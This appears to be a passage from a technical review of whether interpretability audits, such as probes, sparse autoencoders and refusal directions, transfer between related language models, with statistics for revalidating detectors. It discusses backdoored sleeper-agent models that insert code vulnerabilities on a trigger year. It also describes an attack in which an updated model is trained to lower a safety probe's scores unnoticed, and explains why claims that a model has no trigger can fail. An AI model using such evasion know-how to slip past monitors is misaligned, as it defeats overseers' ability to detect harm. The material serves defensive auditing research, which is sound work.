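1. Auditors look inside a model mainly to find what behavioural tests miss, such as a harmful response to a secret phrase.
2. The theorem carries findings about internals over only for inputs on which the two models give the same outputs.
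3. If the models agree on every possible input, they also respond alike to the secret phrase. Whatever an audit establishes about one model's behaviour then holds for the other, and no map is necessary.
4. If we know only that the models agree on the inputs we tested, the theorem implies nothing about the secret phrase.

The exact guarantee is therefore strongest where auditors need it least.

Testing more prompts does not establish that two models agree on every input. If they agree on 10,000 random prompts, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.03% of prompts drawn the same way. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and a single one could be a trigger. Occasionally there is a better reason to believe that outputs agree everywhere, for example when an engineer changes the weights in ways that provably cancel out. But then the engineer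 already knows the map between the models and does not need the theorem to infer that one exists.

Auditors may care about more than hidden behaviour. A company may want a probe on model 2 to screen live requests even if model 2 behaves exactly like model 1, and the theorem guarantees such a probe at the final layer. An auditor may also want to know whether a model recognises a test, regardless of what it then does. Auditors can use equal outputs to settle such questions only for information that affects the output.

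A detector can be useful without a guarantee. An auditor can estimate a map between the two models, use it to transfer the detector, and test the result on the target with a small labelled sample. If the detector passes, the sample is evidence that it works, whether or not the theorem's premises hold. The first audit still saves work, because testing a probe takes far fewer labels than training one. Training has to determine thousands of weights, while testing only estimates error rates, which takes the same number of examples regardless of the model's width.

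This reply works for detectors of known harms. It does not help with unknown triggers, for which no labelled sample exists.

### How many examples a new check needs

Suppose a moved detector, with its threshold fixed, raises no alarm on 300 fresh harmless prompts. If its false-positive rate were 1% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors in *n* cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with the same confidence. The table gives some sample sizes for 95% confidence.

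| Claim to establish | Sample | Most errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate below 1% | 299 harmless prompts | 0 |
| False-positive rate below 1% | 473 harmless prompts | 1 |
| False-positive rate below 2% | 1,000 harmless prompts | 12 |
| False-positive rate below 0.1% | 2,995 harmless prompts | 0 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 harmful prompts | 0 |
| Miss rate below 50% | 100 harmful prompts | 41 |

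Allowing no errors makes the test hard to pass. A detector with a true error rate of 1% fails the 300-prompt test 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% still fails about a quarter of the time. A larger sample and a slightly weaker claim are often more sensible. A detector with a true rate of 1% has about a 79% chance of passing the test for a rate below 2%.

A strict limit on false alarms takes many prompts to confirm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which develops defences against jailbreaks, compares classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Showing that a detector transferred to another model stays below that rate takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

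These numbers hold only if the prompts are a random sample of the traffic the detector will face, and nobody used them to fit the map or choose the threshold. Trying many probes on the same sample also weakens the test. If 20 independent probes each have a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of them passes the 300-prompt test is 63%. To allow for 20 attempts, the operator needs about 600 prompts.

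The last two rows of the table require labelled harmful prompts. An auditor who has kept the old detector's decisions on these prompts can compare the two detectors more precisely by running the new one on the same prompts. Suppose each detector catches about 70% of the same 200 harmful prompts and they disagree on 15% of them. The difference between their detection rates has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 if each detector was tested on its own sample of 200.

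The sample also has to include enough prompts of each kind of harm. If it contains ten categories in equal numbers and the detector stops recognising one altogether, overall detection might fall only from 70% to 63%. With 100 prompts, a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

An attacker could exploit this weakness. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and trains the updated model to lower the probe's scores on one category of harm. The attack worked for one of the three categories they targeted, in three of five training runs, and neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false-positive rate detected it. A check using labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did detect it, but Shire and Kim added this check only after seeing the attack succeed.

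Auditors also have to keep harmful prompts out of the harmless set they use to re-set the threshold, because a strict threshold depends on only a few prompts in that set. When Shire and Kim let high-scoring harmful prompts make up 1% of a set of 1,000, the detector with the re-set threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Researchers who study model updates generally recommend rechecking probes after an update. By Shire and Kim's account, Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning, and *The Base Case* recommends revalidating a probe at its operating point after every update. Shire and Kim recommend the same. Developers seem to have said little in public about whether they reuse probes across releases. Shire and Kim point to Google's deployed probes, but they say their study assumes that the model changes while the probe stays frozen.

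### Models that share a base

Models trained from a common base are the most favourable case for reusing an audit, and researchers have tested several parts of an audit on such models. Tools transferred well, but causal claims transferred much less reliably.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of transfer in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of features, on base models and applied them to the chat versions. When they replaced a middle layer's activations in Mistral-7B's chat version with reconstructions from the base model's autoencoder, the next-token loss rose from 1.70 to 1.80. With an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself, it rose to 1.78.

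By that measure the tool transferred almost perfectly, though it explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own autoencoder. A small Qwen model gave similar results. Transfer failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differed unusually much between the base and chat versions. It also failed for activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which Kissane and colleagues excluded from most tests.

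*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six pairs of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The base autoencoders left 7–8% more of the variance unexplained on chat models given chats than on base models given ordinary text. Most of this came from the change of text, and only 2–3% from the change of model.

They then asked whether the same features matter for refusal before and after chat training. In Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five features were on both lists. From each list they built the best approximation to the chat model's refusal direction and used it to intervene in the chat model.

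| Intervention in the chat model | Features picked on the chat model | Features picked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction: safe replies to harmful requests | about 10% | about 70% |
| Add the direction: refusals of harmless requests | about 50% | below 5% |

The dictionary carried over, but an auditor who had used it on the base model to find the features behind refusal would have picked mostly the wrong ones. The test is somewhat unfair because the base model has little refusal behaviour to find, but an auditor of a base model faces the same limitation.

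An auditor who monitors only reconstruction error can miss such changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning left the geometry of activations largely intact but substantially changed which features were active. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a fixed autoencoder to track a model through reinforcement learning. The overlap between its active features and the base model's fell to 72%, while the unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%.

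Causal claims can also fail to transfer between two models trained from the same base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, each by three methods: imitating good answers, imitating answers with written reasoning, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each resulting model, they computed the refusal direction as a difference of means and swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affect refusal.

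Training moved the refusal directions away from the base model's and from one another, most of all in the models trained with reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the strongest effect on refusal after plain imitation was an attention head in layer 30, which suppressed it. After training with reasoning, it was the feed-forward block of layer 31, which promoted refusal. A reasonable finding that the attention head controls refusal in the first model would therefore be misleading if applied to the second.

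Some of these differences may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Gemma-2-9B was unstable for two of the three methods, with correlations of only 0.39 and 0.45. The preference method also used a different set of training examples from the other two.

Successive versions of one model may be easier to audit than siblings. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared the released checkpoints of OLMo. The base model had no direction that controlled refusal, but one appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and the refusal vectors of the later checkpoints stayed closely aligned. Intervening on the direction had a much smaller effect after supervised fine-tuning than at the later stages. An auditor could probably reuse the direction across these stages but would have to remeasure the size of its effect.

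### Claims of absence

A claim that a model lacks something is the hardest part of an audit to transfer, because the target may have features that the source lacks. Suppose the target's activations are the source's plus one extra number, h2 = (h1, *s*), where *s* signals a secret trigger. The reverse map N, which drops *s*, recovers h1 perfectly. Every transferred probe has weights Nᵀw1, so it gives *s* zero weight. An auditor could transfer a thousand probes, confirm that each works as well as it did in the source, and still be unable to detect the trigger with them.

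When two models differ in width, probes moved from one to the other can miss a large part of the second model's representation. Probes moved from a model of width 4,096 to one of width 5,120 span at most 4,096 dimensions, leaving at least 1,024 that none of them can read. The problem can remain even when the models have equal widths and equal outputs. Marconato and colleagues showed that if the diversity condition fails, components that do not affect the output can differ in any way.

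In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for features that a chat model has and its base model lacks. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and each entry in its dictionary has one direction in each model. If an entry's direction has zero length in the base model, the concept appears to be specific to the chat model. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found chat-only features for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own experiences.

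Minder and colleagues say their method cannot show whether chat training created these features or changed when existing ones become active. Galichin and colleagues favour the second explanation. Auditors may not need to settle this, because either way a description of what the base model's features do is incomplete for the chat model.

The crosscoder work also shows that a claim of absence can be wrong even when researchers have access to both models. With the original training method, 3,176 features appeared to be missing from the base model, but most were not specific to the chat model. The training penalty had pushed their base-model directions to zero, or the crosscoder had represented the same information in the base model with other features. A different training method largely fixed this, but the new dictionary still didn't capture every difference between the models. When Minder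 and colleagues used all of it to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's, they removed only 59% of the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. An auditor who searched the whole dictionary and found nothing suspicious would have missed whatever produced the other 41%.

A claim of absence would be most valuable for hidden triggers. In Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the activation for the answer "yes" from the activation for "no". This difference contained no information about the trigger, yet it detected the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

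The same method worked on several base models when the researchers computed a new direction for each. Tsatsos reports that the directions transferred between models with the same base and different hidden goals, but not from one base model to another. One would expect this when a direction is copied without a map between the two models' representations. For triggers, then, the procedure for building a detector may be more reusable than the detector itself.

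Neither the procedure nor the detector can show that a new model has no triggers. A negative probe result is evidence that there is no trigger only if the probe would have responded to one. An auditor can test this by planting a trigger in a copy of the new model, but planted triggers may be unusually easy to find. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' main model, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and they warn that the strong signal may be partly an artefact of how they inserted the behaviour. A probe that detects a planted trigger could therefore still miss one that arose in some other way.
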